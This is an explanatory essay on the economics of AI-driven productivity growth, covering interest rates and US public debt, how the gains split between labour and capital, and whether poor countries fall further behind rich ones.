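CBO already assumes in its forecast that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth that would otherwise average 1.1%, according to The Center Square. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told the news service that he would now put in a larger boost, though he doesn't think anybody can know the real number.

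### Why interest rates could take back part of the gain

Faster growth tends to raise interest rates. Firms that expect high returns on data centres and machines compete to borrow, and people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. A standard formula describes the second effect:

interest rate = ρ + η × growth of income per person

Here ρ measures how impatient people are, and η measures how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If η is 1, an extra point of growth raises the interest rate by one point. According to *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), Korinek and Suh's model of full automation uses an η of 2, so each extra point of growth raises the return on capital by two points.

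The table shows American debt after twenty years with the extra point, depending on how much interest rates rise. Without AI, the debt would be 140% of GDP.

| Rise in the interest rate | Debt if spending grows with GDP | Debt if spending stays on its old path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119% | 84% |
| Half a point | 129% | 93% |
| One point | 140% | 103% |
| Two points | 165% | 125% |

If interest rates rise as much as growth, the government benefits only to the extent that its spending grows more slowly than the economy. If they rise twice as much, debt could end up higher than without AI. The table somewhat overstates the damage, because a government pays the new rate only on debt it issues or renews. The formula also describes an economy in which everyone foresees the growth and nobody can borrow from abroad. But there is little doubt that faster growth would push interest rates up. CBO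 (2026) expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because it expects productivity to grow faster.

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner considers a boost of 0.9 points a year for ten years, close to the extra point, and argues that the deficit would still widen because interest payments would rise and health care becomes more expensive as people get richer. This is possible, but in the example above, debt ends up higher than without AI only if interest rates rise by more than growth does or spending rises faster than GDP.

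More detailed models mostly find that faster growth would improve public finances but not fully repair them. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could lower annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but that five effects could reverse more than half of that gain. These are higher interest rates; longer lives, which increase spending on pensions and health care; support for displaced workers; an AI arms race that raises defence spending; and a shift of income from wages to profits, which the government taxes less.

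Extra growth also improves public finances more if employment stays high than if many people stop working. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes the high-employment case. If productivity surges, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%, and debt stays at about 100% of GDP.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) are more optimistic about debt. The Center Square reports that in their harshest scenario, many people lose their jobs permanently and almost all the gains go to owners of capital, yet debt in 2056 is about 126% of GDP instead of 175%. The scenario assumes that Congress does nothing for the people who lose their jobs, which Elmendorf neither expects nor recommends. He would start by expanding training and help with finding work.

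The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that AI would fundamentally change the long-run fiscal outlook only if it raised productivity growth permanently. After a temporary boost, the primary deficit would remain unless spending had grown more slowly than GDP in the meantime.

### Who would receive the gain?

A country's income goes partly to workers, as wages and benefits, and partly to the owners of capital, as profits, interest and rent. If average income rises by 21.5% but workers' share shrinks, wages may not rise.

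Suppose income per person is 100 today and labour receives 60% of it. Without AI, income per person would reach 148.6 after twenty years and labour income would reach 89.2. With the extra point, income per person would reach 180.6, and labour income would depend on labour's share of it.

| Labour's share after twenty years | Labour income per person (60 today) | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
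| 60% | 108 | 21.5% higher |
| 55% | 99 | 11% higher |
| 49.4% | 89 | no change |
| 45% | 81 | 9% lower |
| 33% | 60 | 33% lower |

If labour's share of income fell by about eleven points, the whole gain would go to the owners of capital, whose income would be 54% higher than without AI. Wages would still rise by almost half over the twenty years, the same as without AI. For wages not to rise at all over that period, labour's share would have to fall to about a third.

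In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher in 2030 but labour's share has fallen from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group then receive about 1% less than they would have without AI (1.32 × 45% = 59.4%, compared with 60%). Such a large fall in labour's share within a few years would be extraordinary, and the extra point of growth alone doesn't imply one.

Typical wages can also stay flat while average wages rise. Suppose labour's share falls to 55%, leaving total labour income 11% higher than without AI. If the best-paid tenth of workers earned 30% of all wages and received the entire gain, their pay would be 38% higher and everyone else's would be unchanged.

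A worker with a pension fund or shares would receive some of the extra profits, and a government could tax profits and share out the money. American tax law currently makes such redistribution harder. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab at Yale expects an AI boom to improve the budget only modestly, because it would probably shift income away from labour, which the United States taxes at relatively high rates. If the tax rate on labour were ten points higher than on capital, moving eleven points of national income from workers to owners would cost the government about 1.1% of GDP a year, roughly half the primary deficit in the earlier example. Workers and the treasury could therefore both gain little from the same 21.5%.

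### What if only some countries get it?

If only the United States gets the extra point, its lead over Germany in income per person grows from 21% to 47% in twenty years. If only Germany gets it, the two countries end up with the same income per person.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will open up such gaps. Its title refers to the period when the first industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It finds that the United States leads on most measures of AI investment, performance and use, with China second and the European Union third. From 2013 to 2024, private investment in AI came to more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union.

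These figures mostly measure who produces AI, but countries can also gain by using it. The council reports that the United States accounted for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and that Israel and Singapore used Anthropic's Claude most per person. In late 2025, the best models from seven countries were within eleven months of one another. This suggests that rich countries could share much of the growth even if American firms supplied most of the models. Those countries would still have to pay for the models. If a quarter of a 21.5% gain in Dutch output went to American companies as fees, Dutch incomes would rise by about 16%.

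According to the council, middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because many of their people lack electricity.

The council also claims that the Trump administration's deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 points a year to American growth for two decades, making the economy 6% to 17% larger by 2045. At the top of this range, ordinary policy would provide most of the extra point. But the council works for the president whose policies it is judging, and Denison's list of small gains from large reforms is another reason to doubt the estimate.

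Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. For the gap to widen fivefold in 225 years, Britain had to grow only about 0.7 points a year faster than Mali. Two countries would diverge somewhat faster if only one had an extra point of growth, but twenty years of it would produce only about an eighth of the divergence between Britain and Mali, measured on a logarithmic scale.

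Latham-Proença, who wrote both the post and its technical note, assumes that poor countries get the same boost as rich ones after a fixed delay. In his model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. In his example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year to run saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country adopts them about ten years later.

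If growth stays high, the delay eventually leaves this gap between immediate and late adoption:

income with immediate adoption / income with delayed adoption = e^(B × D)

Here B is the boost to annual growth and D is the delay in years. Latham-Proença assumes a boost of 16 points and a delay of ten years, which gives e^1.6, or almost five. With a boost of one point, the result is e^0.1, so adopting immediately makes the country only 10.5% richer than adopting late would. The large gap in his model therefore comes mostly from explosive growth in rich countries.

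The small gap would also close if the extra point lasted only twenty years. The poor country would get the extra growth from year ten to year thirty, and would catch up to the income it would have had with immediate adoption after growth in the rich countries had slowed. By then, it would have lost almost two years' worth of income.

Assuming a fixed delay for poor countries may be too optimistic. Latham-Proença cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how much countries use them has widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. If a poor country got only 47% of the extra point, it would gain about 10% in twenty years instead of 21.5%, and it would not catch up later. The loss may be smaller, though, because one extra point may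 depend much less on robots than 16 would, and software is far cheaper than robots to send to Lilongwe.

### Can a small difference matter enormously?

Lucas gave the classic argument for caring about growth rates, writing that once one starts to think about their consequences for human welfare, "it is hard to think about anything else." He compared India, where income per person grew by 1.4% a year from 1960 to 1980, with South Korea, where it grew by 7%. At those rates, Indian incomes would double every fifty years and Korean incomes every ten.

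Cowen extends the argument to rich countries in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. He writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly every year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. He also argues that we should not care much less about people's well-being just because they live far in the future. If he is right, faster growth that lasts is worth more than almost any short-lived benefit.

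Neither example closely matches the extra point. India's and South Korea's growth rates were more than five points apart, and Cowen's comparison covers 120 years, long enough for one point a year to make a country more than three times as rich. But if the gain from a twenty-year boost is permanent, everyone born later also benefits, so on Cowen's view the boost could still be worth a great deal.

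Latham-Proença values a given percentage rise in income equally for everyone. A 21.5% rise therefore counts as much for someone who earns $4,200 a year as for an American who earns $90,000, although the first gains about $900 and the second about $19,000. In Coefficient Giving's units, a 1% rise for one person for one year is worth $500, and a year of healthy life is worth $100,000.

On this scale, if a temporary extra point of growth arrives ten years late, each person in a poor country loses about one year of healthy life. Across the roughly 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, that is equivalent to around 160 million lives. Latham-Proença's own scenario, with explosive growth, gives 1.86 billion. Both numbers depend heavily on how one converts income into healthy years, and he calls his own "too fragile for a literal bet". But even if the true value were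 a tenth as large, few policies could match it.

Even if all this is true, the extra point might not be a break in history. The value of a gain depends on how many people receive it, how poor they are and how long it lasts, but a break in history requires life to change in kind, or so fast that past experience is no longer a guide. By Latham-Proença's method, a year in which everyone in the world is 1% richer is worth more than twenty times as much as one in which the Dutch are 21.5% richer, yet hardly anyone would notice the 1% gain.
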